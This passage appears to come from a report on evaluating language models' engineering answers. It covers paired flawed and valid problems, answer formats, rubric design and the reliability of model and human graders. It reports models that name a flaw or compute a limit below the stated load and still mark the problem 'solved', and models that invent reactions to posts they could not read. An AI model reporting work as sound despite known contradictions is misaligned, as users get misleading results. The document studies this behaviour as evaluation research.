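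However, a repair involves a choice. Fable 5.1 relied on the description of the ground rather than the measurement, but the measurement may be correct. The ground may be stiffer in one place than another, or somebody may have bolted the beam down. In either case, the lifted-end solution is wrong. The repair depends on an important assumption, and it is useful to a reader who can see and judge that assumption.

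A program that reads only the status can't do that, so it would treat all 11 repaired answers as solutions to the original problem. Six of the replies mentioned the repair in a free-text "reason" field, which a program could also search. The other five mentioned it only in the prose.

Naming the flaw and then calculating as if it weren't there is harder to defend. Five of Opus 4.8's eight noted replies did this, for instance by giving the bending moment left in a beam after a load it could never have carried. Neither an engineer nor a program can use that number. A scorer who groups all noted replies would treat these five the same as Fable 5.1's.

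"Failure" is the right word when software acts on the status, and "repair" is fair when an engineer reads the full reply and the numbers fit a possible version of the problem. The study's answer format made it difficult to serve both the software and the engineer, because a model that reported "cannot solve" had to leave the answers blank. A better format would let a model mark the problem as flawed and also give numbers for a corrected version.

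### Why both twins should count

A model that refused every problem would reject all 30 flawed twins but solve none of the valid ones, so the average of its rejection and solving rates would be 50%. A model that solved every valid problem and accepted every flawed one would get the same average. Yang and Wang therefore also counted joint successes, which are pairs where the model solves the valid twin and rejects the flawed one.

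| Model | Valid twins solved (of 30) | Flawed twins rejected (of 30) | Average | Joint successes (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 30 | 50% | 0 |
| Solves every valid twin, rejects nothing | 30 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 53% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 | 77% | 16 |
| Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 87% | 22 |

Opus 4.8's average score is barely higher than that of a model that refuses everything. Its lead over that model is larger on the joint score, but it is still far behind the other two models.

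The joint score can't replace the separate ones, because it doesn't show why a model failed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost many pairs, but GPT-5.5 mainly had trouble solving the valid problems, while Opus 4.8 mainly had trouble rejecting the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 rejected the flawed problem in 16 of the 18 pairs whose valid problem it solved, and Opus 4.8 did so in 5 of 25.

Pairs can also contain clues to the answer or the flaw. In five of the six valid gauge problems, the gauge reading was the answer to one of the questions. Haiku 4.5 got that quantity right in five of the six valid twins, but in none of the five similar problems without a gauge. In the original set, the changed value was almost enough to tell flawed twins from valid ones, because the impossible loads and speeds tended to be extreme. A model could have done well by flagging large numbers.

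The later study removed that clue by drawing the stated values for valid and impossible problems from the same range. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol still rejected all 70 impossible beams and disks, and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69. None of the three rejected a valid problem. The best models evidently don't need the clue, but it may have helped weaker models in the original set.

### Offering "flawed" as a status

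"Cannot solve" is an awkward answer for a model that has found a contradiction, because it sounds like an admission that the model isn't capable enough. Yang and Wang retested four Anthropic models with a form that offered "flawed" instead, with a list of defect types to choose from and a space to name the flaw. The prompt still didn't tell the models to check the problem. Each model also answered with the original form over the same period. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the original form and the number after it is for the new one.

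| Model | Flawed twins rejected | Valid twins solved | Valid twins rejected | Joint successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 7 |

With the new form, the models rejected more of the flawed twins, nearly all of them, but three of the four models solved fewer of the valid ones. Sonnet 5.5 rejected three more flawed twins and solved four fewer valid ones, so its joint score fell by one. Scoring only the flawed twins would have made the new form look like an improvement for all four models.

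Most of the lost solutions were wrong or missing answers, not false alarms. Sonnet 5.5 lost four solutions with the new form without rejecting any valid twins. The study doesn't explain why a different status field would make calculations worse. Sonnet 5's figures are the least reliable, because a usage limit cut its run short and six of its 16 attempts at flawed twins with the original form ended without a reply.

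The new form probably did more than give the models a better label. Opus 4.8 left most of the flaws it missed unstated in the first round, but it rejected all 30 with the new form. A list that includes "contradictory data" and "physically impossible" may well prompt a model to look for those flaws.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested the effect of a form more directly, though outside engineering. Models read a social media post that showed the number of replies but not their text, and were asked to describe the public's reaction. When GPT-5.5 answered in ordinary prose, it invented a reaction in 2% of attempts. When it had to fill in a form whose fields required an answer, it invented one in all 40 attempts. When every field also accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank, it invented none.

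The extra option did not help every model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still invented a reaction in 90% of attempts. The type of field also mattered. In a second test, about customer calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 always chose a mood for the customer from the required list, but wrote in the free-text quotation field that no quotation was available. An engineering form that has fields only for a number and a status leaves as little room for a qualification as the list of moods did.

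### A separate status for each answer

If models report "solved" to avoid throwing away good answers, giving each answer its own status should fix this. The later study tested this on 20 overloaded beams, each with three questions that could still be answered and one that could not. With the ordinary form, Opus 5 rejected 3 of the 20. When instructed to report "cannot solve" if any quantity had no valid value, it rejected 10. With a separate status for each answer, it rejected 14, and in all 14 it answered the other three questions correctly.

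This apparent solution didn't carry over to new problems. Of 40 new impossible beam and disk problems, Opus 5 rejected 19 with the reworded single status and 20 with separate statuses.

A separate test also contradicted this explanation. If models accept impossible problems to save their valid answers, they should reject fewer when there are more valid answers to save. The researchers expected Opus 5's rejection rate to fall by at least 30 percentage points when they added three answerable questions, but it rose from 14 of 20 to 18 of 20. Separate statuses may still be worth having because they let a reader keep the valid answers, but they don't reliably make a model report a flaw.

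### Asking only whether the design is possible

The later study largely rules out another possible explanation for missed overloads, that the models can't calculate the collapse load accurately enough. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most 2 of 20 overloaded beams, some of which carried 30% more than their collapse load. When the models were asked only for the collapse load, in separate questions, their typical error was at most 0.014%.

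The researchers then mixed the 40 new impossible designs with 40 valid ones and asked only whether the beam could carry the load or the disk could reach the speed. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and no valid ones. When it had to give a full set of answers for the same designs, with the reworded single status, it marked 21 of the 40 impossible ones "solved". In 10 of those 21 replies it wrote that the load or speed exceeded the limit, and in 5 more it printed a limit lower than the stated value.

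Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted only the beams. It rejected all 20 impossible beams when asked the simple question, but in full answers it accepted six and failed to answer another six. GPT-6-Luna attempted only the disks. It rejected none of the 20 valid disks when asked the simple question, but in full answers it wrongly rejected 10 to 13 of them, depending on the form.

This is good evidence that the ability to judge a design and the habit of reporting that judgement are separate, at least in Opus 5. It doesn't prove that the model had made the judgement while writing each full answer, because the simple question was a different task. An engineering firm could still ask the simple question first and go on to the calculation only if the answer is yes. The researchers also suggest this, but they have not tested how many errors it would prevent in practice.

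The original study allowed no tools, unlike most engineering work, so the later study let Opus 5 run Python code. The model still accepted 28 of 38 impossible beams and disks. In 22 of those 28 cases, its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

### The same model on different days

Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed twins in its first three runs. About a day later, with the same prompts and model name, it rejected 12. It still solved 28 of the 30 valid twins, compared with 29 in its first run, so its ability to do the mechanics had hardly changed.

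Chance is a poor explanation for a drop that large. The first three runs average 26 rejections. If each of the 30 replies independently had that success rate, the total would usually vary by about 2 in either direction, but 12 is 14 below the average. The replies may not be independent, since problems of the same type tend to succeed or fail together, but that dependence would have to be very strong to explain the drop. Anthropic may have changed the model or its settings between the runs. Yang and Wang could not tell which explanation was right.

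The drop removed most of the gap in one of the study's main comparisons. In the first round, Opus 5 had 23 rejections to the older Opus 4.8's 7, which looked like clear progress between versions. In the second, it led by only 12 to 9. Sonnet 5.5 was much steadier, with 28, 29, 28 and 27 rejections in its four runs. Comparisons of two models on this behaviour should include several runs of each over the same period.

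A model's total can stay nearly the same between runs while its verdicts on individual problems change. In the later study, Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 impossible disks in one run and 8 in another, but it gave the same verdict in both runs on only 11 of the 18.

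## Designing a rubric for the three behaviours

Yang and Wang could score replies with a program because each flawed problem had one known flaw and each reply ended with a status. Most engineering answers are free text, so scoring them requires a rubric. The rubric's writer has to make six choices, and each can change which of two answers scores higher.

### What the grader looks for

A criterion should describe something that a grader can find in the text. *Performance Criteria for Quality in Problem Solving* (Elger, Beller and colleagues, 2003) breaks good problem solving in engineering courses into 30 objectives that a teacher can observe and measure. It gives "engineers communicate clearly" as an example of an objective that is too broad. "Shows awareness of assumptions" is also too broad. "States whether the 10 kN/m includes its safety factor" is better, because two graders can point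 to the sentence or agree that it is missing.

The rubric must also forbid the grader from filling in what an answer leaves out. An expert who reads wL²/8 knows that the solver assumed the supports were free to rotate, and may give credit for that assumption even if the solver never stated it. When Liu and colleagues scored answers to mathematical modelling contests, they told their model judge to treat anything not stated in the answer as absent and to quote the answer for every mark.

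The model's instructions also affect what the score measures. In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, the prompt required a section listing two to four key assumptions, each with a one-line justification, and told the model to verify that its answer was physically reasonable. A high score there means that the model can produce sensible assumptions on request, but not that it would mention them to an engineer who only asked for a beam size. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of office and professional work, tests what models recognise without being told to look for it, which is closer to ordinary use.

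The hardest part is rewarding disclosure without rewarding empty words. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a tool that drafts and prunes rubrics. The tool's instructions reject the criterion "Labels any assumed values as assumptions" as hedging and suggest "States the assumed value and applies it consistently throughout the calculation" instead. The replacement catches an answer that states one value and uses another, but it doesn't require the answer to label the value as assumed. An answer that reads "the yield strength is 275 MPa" and uses that figure throughout would pass, although the reader can't tell whether the figure came from the question or from the model. A criterion for engineering needs to require that the answer both identifies the value as assumed and uses it in the calculation.

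The same instructions advise against criteria that reward "data unavailable" over a reasonable assumption. That suits a task where any sensible figure will do, but if a problem is missing a fact that determines the answer, the tool might delete the criterion that tests whether the model noticed the omission.

### Yes/no items or graded levels

Teachers often grade in levels. A University of Idaho scale for students' assumptions runs from missing or incorrect, through implicit, to explicit, complete and justified. The scale shows students how to improve, and its middle level covers sound assumptions that they make but don't write down.

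The scale has a drawback for comparing models because its top level combines three properties (explicit, justified and complete), and an answer can have some without the others. Suppose a solution to the beam problem states that the floor holds the top of the beam and explains why, but never mentions the safety factor. This answer is explicit and justified but incomplete, so one grader may put it near the top and another in the middle, and both scores are consistent with the scale. Asking a separate yes/no question about each property removes that difficulty and shows which one was missing.

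*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with human graders on general research questions, first with yes/no verdicts and then with a third verdict for partial credit. Macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the different verdicts, was about 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Part of that drop occurs because graders agree by chance less often when there are three verdicts. Still, if graders can't agree on what "partly" means, the extra level adds little information.

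*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared numerical scales using 12 people and six models. The people and the models agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10. This is a reason to avoid the 0 to 10 scale, but it doesn't show that 0 to 5 is better than yes/no.

Even yes/no criteria leave room for judgement. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, pairs of experts judging whether answers met each criterion had a Cohen's kappa of 0.589. Rewording the criteria may not resolve such disagreements. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made model judges agree more with one another but not with people.

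Yes/no items seem the better default for scoring the three behaviours. Graded levels are useful where the steps between them are clear. For example, a model might not check its result, check it, or check it and act on what it finds.

### General or problem-specific criteria

A rubric criterion can be general enough to apply to any problem, or it can name the fact that matters in a particular one. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) gives a medical example. A general rubric might require an answer to "include all relevant clinical facts", and a specific one might require paracetamol guidance for a user who weighs 50 kg. The general version leaves the grader to work out which facts are relevant. In engineering, the grader would have to find the consequential assumptions, which is a large part of solving the problem.

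*RubricRAG* (2026) found that model judges were better at telling good answers from bad ones when they used rubrics people had written for each question than when they used coarser rubrics or none. When models wrote the rubrics unaided, the criteria were mostly sensible but generic.

Specific criteria take a long time to write because every new problem needs its own. Sharma and colleagues spent more than 2,800 hours building a benchmark of 101 questions with 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours a question. Starting from an existing marking scheme can save effort. *EngiBench* (2025), an engineering benchmark, takes official scoring standards from modelling contests and uses a language model to arrange them into a rubric. Two reviewers with engineering backgrounds check each rubric, and prize-winning contestants settle disagreements.

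### The modelling-contest study

Liu and colleagues provide the strongest quantitative evidence for problem-specific criteria. They used 97 problems from the China Postgraduate Mathematical Contest in Modeling, many of them about engineering and industrial systems. A language model split each problem into subtasks, and experts corrected the split. For each subtask, their framework scores seven stages: identifying the problem, formulating it, developing assumptions, constructing a model, solving it, writing the code and analysing the results.

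A language model then drafted three to five criteria for every subtask and stage, and experts checked and revised them. The model was instructed to use the subtask's own terms in each criterion and to avoid vague criteria such as "whether the goal is clear". In a radar-tracking problem, for instance, the criteria for assumptions cover whether the solution states its assumptions about the Earth's shape and the sensors' movement, about measurement noise, and about sensors whose clocks disagree. The judge rates each criterion on six levels, from fully met to completely unmet.

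Three mathematics students who had won modelling medals, two of them doctoral candidates, also scored the reports as experts. Liu and colleagues compared their scores with those from the team's own framework, which uses problem-specific criteria, and from a general rubric with four headings, such as "modeling rigor". The intraclass correlation with the experts' scores was 0.673 for the framework and 0.012 for the general rubric.

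Specificity probably explains some of this gap. One report on radar tracking received between 8.5 and 9 out of 10 under every general heading, although its code did not run. Under the specific criteria, the code scored zero in two of the four subtasks. Another report replaced the methods the problem prescribed with more fashionable ones. It scored 8.5 to 9.5 under the general headings but only 1.5 for its assumptions in one subtask.

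But other differences between the two rubrics could also have widened the gap:

- The experts scored the same criterion items as the framework. Two graders who share a checklist will tend to agree more than two who don't, even if the checklist omits something important.
- The general rubric's scores were mostly between 6.5 and 8.5, so it had little spread with which to follow the experts.
- The ICC is the absolute-agreement version, so generous marking lowers it.
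- The framework averages many more items, which cancels out more of the judge's random error.

The second and third points can have a large effect. Suppose four reports score 3, 4, 5 and 6 from experts, and 7.0, 7.2, 7.4 and 7.6 under a general rubric. The reports are in the same order both times, yet this ICC is only 0.07. A coefficient of 0.012 therefore doesn't prove that the general rubric failed to separate good reports from bad ones. A fairer test would have experts give overall marks without seeing either rubric, and would compare rankings as well as scores.

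Models scored lower on the framework's later stages. They did best at identifying and formulating problems, and usually scored only 2 to 3 out of 10 for code and for analysing results. Larger Qwen models were better at the early stages but not consistently better at the late ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are probably out of date.

To find out why assumptions scored badly, Liu and colleagues took every subtask with an assumptions score below 8 and had a language model group the judge's comments by cause. A subtask could have several causes. The percentages in the paper's text differ from those in its table.

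| Cause of a low score for assumptions | Range across four models, in the text | Range across four models, in the table |
|---|---|---|
| The report states an assumption that could be tested but does not test it | about 78–83% | 67–74% |
| The report relies on an ideal condition, such as noise-free data, without declaring it | about 11–17% | 38–46% |
| The assumption is unrealistic | under 6% | 0–1.3% |

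In both versions, unchecked assumptions are the most common cause and unrealistic ones the least common. The versions differ on how common hidden idealisations, or unstated assumptions, are. If the share is 15%, a rubric could treat leaving an assumption unstated as a minor fault compared with failing to test it, but at 40% it would need about as much attention. A model sorted the comments, which came from a model judge, so neither column is a direct count of what the reports contained.

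The causes suggest a rubric item for whether a solution checks its assumptions against the available information, which a simple list of assumptions would not show. For example, a solution can state that the noise in its data is independent without plotting the data to check. In the beam problem, it can state that the floor holds the top flange without checking the floor drawing, if the problem supplied one.

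### When a criterion applies

Some criteria make sense only for some problems. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, has 93 criteria that apply to every task and 36 that apply only under certain conditions. When a conditional criterion doesn't apply, the scorer leaves it out and rescales the others in its category, so that the category keeps its share of the total. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' drafting instructions require a rubric to omit criteria for any stage that is irrelevant to a subtask and to give the reason.

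How the scorer treats criteria that don't apply to a problem changes the score, and only removing them gives a score that reflects what the answer did. If two of ten equally weighted items don't apply and an answer meets six of the other eight, it scores 60% when the two count as failed, 80% when they count as met and 75% when the scorer removes them.

Whether a criterion applies should depend on the problem, not on the answer. The criterion "If the answer assumes a value, it says so" does not apply when an answer shows no working, because the grader can find no assumed value. A model could therefore raise its score by showing less. *Rubricon* warns of a similar fault in criteria such as "Does not fabricate data", which a blank page satisfies. The rubric writer can avoid both faults by listing the consequential assumptions in advance and asking about each one.

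For the complete version of a problem, the rubric needs to replace "reports the missing fact" with a penalty for claiming that a fact is missing. Marking the item as not applicable would let these false alarms pass.

A grader may also be unable to tell whether an answer meets a criterion, for example because the end of the answer is missing. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, has a "cannot assess" verdict for such cases, which graders should use rarely. Scorers should count these verdicts separately from criteria that don't apply, since a large number of "cannot assess" verdicts points to a fault in the test.

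### How much each criterion is worth

Zheng, Qiao and Huang (2026), in *TPS-CalcBench*, scored calculations for the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles. Their rubric gives each of eight criteria 0, 1 or 2 points and then weights them:

score = 100 × Σ wᵢ (sᵢ / 2).

Choosing the right formula has a weight of 0.20. Stating and justifying key assumptions has the lowest weight, 0.05, because it "affects trustworthiness rather than correctness". An answer that states no assumptions can therefore score 95 out of 100.

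That weight is defensible for its own benchmark, because Zheng and colleagues accepted only problems that could be solved from the data given, so a correct solver has little left to assume. But a rubric's weights for complete problems don't transfer to incomplete ones. The same weight would be a mistake for the beam question, where the assumptions decide which beam the reader buys.

Experts' weights can also conflict with other judgements of what is important. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared the weights in 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computer tasks with votes on which criteria were essential. The votes came from a panel of five expert characters simulated by GPT-5.5. The researchers could rank the criteria in 48 of the rubrics, and in 10 of those, the weights tended to give more marks to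 criteria the panel considered less essential. Because the panel was simulated, the human experts may have been right in some of these 10 cases.

Aich and colleagues also calculated how much of the score an answer would keep if it failed one core criterion and met everything else. With positive weights, the answer keeps

1 − wᵢ / Σw.

In the worst case for each rubric, the score left after a failure averaged 95%. Long rubrics produce high scores automatically, since failing one of 20 equally weighted items also leaves 95%. But a reader can't tell from a score of 95% whether the response lost marks for its layout or for the fact the design depended on.

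If a rubric leaves out the weights, the judge has to decide how much each criterion counts. Suppose one answer states its assumptions but skips the checks, and another does the reverse. A rubric that only lists both criteria doesn't determine which answer is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested model judges on conflicts of this kind. In 29.8% of confirmed conflicts, GPT-6.1-Sol gave no reason for preferring one criterion to the other, so its verdict depended on an unstated assumption.

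### Failures that other merits can't offset

When a rubric score is a weighted sum, an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the marks by meeting easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula, which divides the total weight of the criteria met by the sum of the positive weights. Sharma and colleagues mark some criteria as mandatory by giving them weights of 4 or 5 instead of 1 to 3, but two criteria weighted 3 still add more to the score than one weighted 5.

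One way to prevent this is to group criteria so that an answer earns the marks only if it meets all of them. Grouping works well for a stated assumption and the calculation that should follow from it.

A stricter method is to gate the score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which concerns scores used to train models, sets the whole score to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Meeting other criteria cannot offset the failure, but the score no longer distinguishes a nearly adequate answer from a useless one.

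A cap is milder because it limits the total without erasing it. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* caps the score for the assumptions stage at 4 out of 10 when an assumption contradicts the problem. This cap will seldom change the score, because the 7-point deduction for the same fault already leaves at most 3. It matters only when the judge notices the contradiction but records it as a smaller error.

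The same benchmark also lowers a stage's score when the stages it depends on scored poorly. It averages those stages' scores, divides the average by 10, and multiplies the stage's own score by the result. If a stage scores 10 but depends on two others that scored 10 and 3, its score becomes 6.5. This makes sense in engineering, because correct algebra based on a wrong assumption still gives a wrong beam design. However, a low algebra score no longer shows whether the algebra was wrong, so a benchmark should publish the original stage scores too.

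These choices change the totals so much that a score is hard to interpret without its rubric. With one judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.0 out of 10 when the judge scored all eight stages in a single pass, and 2.9 under the full scheme. Removing the multiplication from the full scheme raised the average only to 4.1, so most of the difference came from the stricter stage rubrics, the caps and the checks on the whole solution.

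### A rubric for the beam

The consequential gaps in the original beam question are the safety factor, the sideways restraint and the sag limit. Consider three invented answers.

- **Bare number:** "Use an IPE 200."
- **General disclaimer:** "Use an IPE 200. This is a preliminary result based on standard assumptions, and a qualified engineer should verify it."
- **Assumptions and a question:** "I assume that the 10 kN/m does not include a safety factor and that the floor holds the top of the beam sideways. With a factor of 1.5, an IPE 220 is strong enough, but it sags 29 mm. An IPE 240 sags 21 mm, which meets a limit of span/250, and an IPE 270 sags 14 mm, which meets span/360. Which limit applies?"

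The rubric below has six yes/no items worth 10 marks in total.

| Criterion | Marks | Bare number | General disclaimer | Assumptions and a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The section can carry at least 45 kNm when held sideways | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The answer states whether the load includes its safety factor, and calculates accordingly | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The answer states what holds the top of the beam, or allows for buckling | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
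| The answer gives the sag of a beam that it proposes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The answer confirms the moment or the section modulus by a second method | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The answer asks for the sag limit, states an assumed limit or gives the choice for several limits | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The disclaimer gets no points because it adds no information about this beam beyond the bare number. It might have scored higher under a general rubric, because a lenient grader asked only whether the answer states assumptions could count the phrase "standard assumptions".

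*KWBench* has a useful test for a draft rubric. Its designers predict the common mistakes on each task. The rubric is too easy if an answer that makes those mistakes would still pass the mandatory criteria. The most likely mistake here is to design for strength and forget sag. An answer could state the factor and the restraint, confirm the moment by a second method and recommend the IPE 220 without mentioning sag. It would score 7 out of 10 even though the beam sags more than a limit of span/250 allows.

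A cap fixes this by limiting the total to 4 if the answer does not deal with the sag limit in any of the three ways listed. The IPE 220 answer then falls from 7 to 4. It still scores above the answer that gave only a number, which seems fair because it disclosed two of the three consequential points. A gate would have given both answers zero.

The rubric so far would also reward a model that asked for the sag limit every time, so the test needs a complete version of the problem:

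*Choose the lightest IPE section in 275 MPa steel for a 6 m simply supported floor beam. It carries 10 kN/m in total, to be multiplied by 1.5 for the strength check. The floor holds the top of the beam sideways. Under the unmultiplied load, the sag must not exceed span/250.*

The correct answer is now the IPE 240. The items on the safety factor, the restraint and the missing limit no longer apply, and their six marks go to the result, which is now worth eight. The sag figure and the second method are still worth one mark each. A response loses four marks if it says a fact is missing or asks for one that the problem gives, but the total can't fall below zero.

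Suppose each of the three answers reflects a model's fixed habit, and a fourth model always offers two beams and asks which sag limit applies.

| Habit | Incomplete version | Complete version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a bare number | 2 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Adds a general disclaimer | 2 | 8 | 5.0 |
| States assumptions, and asks only when a fact is missing | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Always asks for the sag limit | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

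The average score identifies the best habit but, as with the paired flawed and valid problems, it doesn't distinguish between opposite faults. Always giving just a number and always asking a question score almost equally poorly.

The average also depends on how many problems of each kind the benchmark contains. If nine in ten were complete, the model that gives bare numbers would average 7.4 and the model that always asks would average 0.9. If nine in ten were incomplete, the same models would average 2.6 and 8.1. A benchmark should therefore report results for the complete and incomplete versions separately, with separate scores in each for the result, the assumptions, the checks and the response to missing facts.

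## Grading by people and by models

The beam rubric gives two marks to an answer that states what stops the top of the beam from moving sideways. A program could award these marks by searching for the word "restraint". A model or a structural engineer could instead read the answer and judge it, though the engineer would cost much more. All three make mistakes, and a grader that is reliable for one behaviour may be unreliable for another.

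### Finding a phrase and finding a gap

Suppose an answer reads: "I assume that the steel yields at 275 MPa. With a factor of 1.5 the moment is 67.5 kNm, so an IPE 220 is strong enough." A one-line program can find "I assume". But the answer also relies on an unstated assumption, that the floor keeps the top of the beam from moving sideways. To notice the omission, a grader has to know that slender beams can buckle sideways and that the calculation ignores this. In effect, the grader has to solve the problem, work out what the solution depends on, and compare that with the assumptions the answer states.

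A problem-specific criterion moves this work to the rubric's writer, but it covers only the solutions the writer foresaw. For example, a solver might make the steel and a concrete floor act as one beam. That design relies on the connectors between them, which the rubric doesn't mention.

In one *EngiBench* problem, eight people pull on ropes to control the tilt of a drum. According to the published marking notes, a model's answer gained credit for stating that it ignored damping because the calculation covered such a short time. It lost marks because its torque formula contained sin(π/2), which is right only if every rope pulls at a right angle. The first assumption is stated in words, so a word search would find it, but the second appears in the quoted working only as a term in a formula.

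Missing facts in a question are just as hard to notice. For *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains open medical models, a clinician read 60 items of training data and marked 10 questions as ambiguous. Gemini 3.6 Flash flagged five of those 10, and Gemma-4-31B flagged three. The sample is small and the labels are one clinician's opinion, but the result suggests that a model judge without a list of the gaps will miss many of them.

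### What each grader can do, and what it costs

| Behaviour | Fixed program | Model judge | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating an assumption | Finds set phrases | Recognises a listed assumption in any wording, but may accept half of it | Can spot assumptions missing from the list, but may credit one that the answer never states |
| Checking a result | Repeats the arithmetic shown | Recognises a second method or a limiting case, but may accept "I have verified this" | Can judge whether the check would expose a likely mistake, but may overlook slips |
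| Flagging a missing fact | Reads a status field | Recognises a question or warning in prose | Can judge whether the fact matters, but other experts may disagree |

Grading programs are cheap to run and give the same result every time, but they can fail badly on unexpected wording. On a general multiple-choice test, the program used for *MeditronFO* accepted only answers in the form "the answer is (X)". It found no answer in that form in 40.7% of the responses from one model, EuroLLM-22B-Instruct, and marked them wrong. After medical training, that share fell to 2.0% and the score rose by 16.2 points, mostly because more responses used the accepted form. Similarly, a search for "I assume" would miss an assumption written as "taking the efficiency as 70%".

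Simple programs also can't check most rubric items. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a model tried to assign 75 rubric items on summaries, medical conversations and chat to four simple programs, and found none that the programs could check. Those programs only looked for things like repetition and cut-off endings, so programs that check units or arithmetic could cover more items in engineering.

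Model judges are very accurate when they compare a final answer with a reference. On a hand-checked sample of 300 closed problems from *EngiBench*, GPT-4.1 graded 98.67% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98.33%, with a 2% tolerance for numerical answers. Rubric items are harder to grade because the judge must decide whether a passage counts as what the item describes.

Grading by models costs far less than grading by people. *Agreement Without Alignment* reports nearly 130,000 judge requests for about $237, or less than a fifth of a cent each, though most of the texts were short. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) puts the cost of marking one student's homework with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 10 cents. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) needed about 500 hours of skilled human work to check 2,458 rubric items.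 That is about 12 minutes per item for two people to judge it independently and for disagreements to be settled. At $60 an hour, each item would cost about $12.

### EngiBench's open-ended problems

The open-ended level of *EngiBench* is the best-documented attempt to combine model and human grading in engineering. It has 43 problems from modelling competitions held between 2010 and 2024, such as scheduling the pens on a sheep farm without knowing how many ewes will conceive. Each rubric covers up to four abilities, worth up to 10 points each: extracting the relevant information, reasoning with engineering knowledge, balancing competing objectives, and handling uncertainty. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored every answer, and the researchers averaged the two scores. Annotators with engineering backgrounds then reviewed and adjusted the result, a step the paper calls calibration.

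The researchers also published the scores given by the models alone and by people alone. The table shows some of these scores for the problems as originally worded.

| Solver | Models only | People only | Models, then calibrated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 8.70 | 8.74 | 8.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.05 | 7.21 | 7.11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.71 | 6.97 | 6.66 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.58 | 6.71 | 6.79 |
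| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.00 | 6.06 | 6.20 |
| Llama 4 | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 3.78 | 4.11 | 4.04 |

The average scores given by human graders alone and by model graders alone differ by a mean of 0.17 points across the 16 language models, and by at most 0.33. Switching from one set of graders to the other moves no model more than two places in the ranking. The researchers conclude that automatic scoring is practical for large-scale use, and the table supports this conclusion for ranking models that differ so much in quality.

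Both judges were also among the models tested, which could have biased the scores, but there is no sign that it did. On average, the judges scored the five OpenAI and Google models 0.17 points lower than people did, and the other 11 models 0.04 points lower.

Calibration reduced the average gap between the models' scores and their human-only scores from 0.17 to 0.10, but its effect on individual models is harder to interpret. For half of the models, the calibrated score isn't between the uncalibrated and human-only scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is lower than both and GPT-4.1 Mini's is higher than both, so GPT-4.1 Mini ranks second in the calibrated scores but not in the other two sets. The paper doesn't explain why calibration moved these scores outside that range.

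The main weakness is that all of these figures are averages, which can agree even when individual scores don't. If a judge's score for each answer were wrong by about 2 points in a random direction, its average over 43 answers would be wrong by only about 2/√43 = 0.3 points. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), a study of traits such as deference and boldness, reports correlations of 0.14 to 0.60 between human and model ratings of single answers, but substantially better agreement between averages for each model.

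*EngiBench* therefore gives good evidence that model judges can rank models, but little evidence about whether they score individual answers correctly. It also has no separate score for stated assumptions. The drum answer earned 2 of 4 points on one uncertainty item because it mentioned that people differ in strength and reaction time but did not calculate the effect. Those points were added to a total that also covers many other things.

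### How well experts agree

Comparing a judge with experts makes sense only if the experts agree with one another. The closest evidence to engineering calculation comes from *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026). Four physics instructors independently scored 20 handwritten exam answers by first-year engineering students, who had to work out where and how fast a stone thrown from a roof would land. The instructors' agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.88 overall but only 0.28 for mid-level answers.

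Part of that drop occurs because mid-level answers have similar totals, so the same differences between graders produce a lower ICC. But partly correct work also needs the most interpretation, and agreement between GPT-4o and the instructors fell on these answers too. Scoring became more consistent in the second round with a finer checklist, but that round also used a different set of ten answers, so the checklist may not explain all of the improvement.

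*Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a paper on programming notebooks, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 between two instructors on 130 question scores. A model agreed more closely with each instructor, with kappas of 0.87 and 0.84. The scores came from only five students' work, so this shows at most that a model can be about as consistent as a second instructor.

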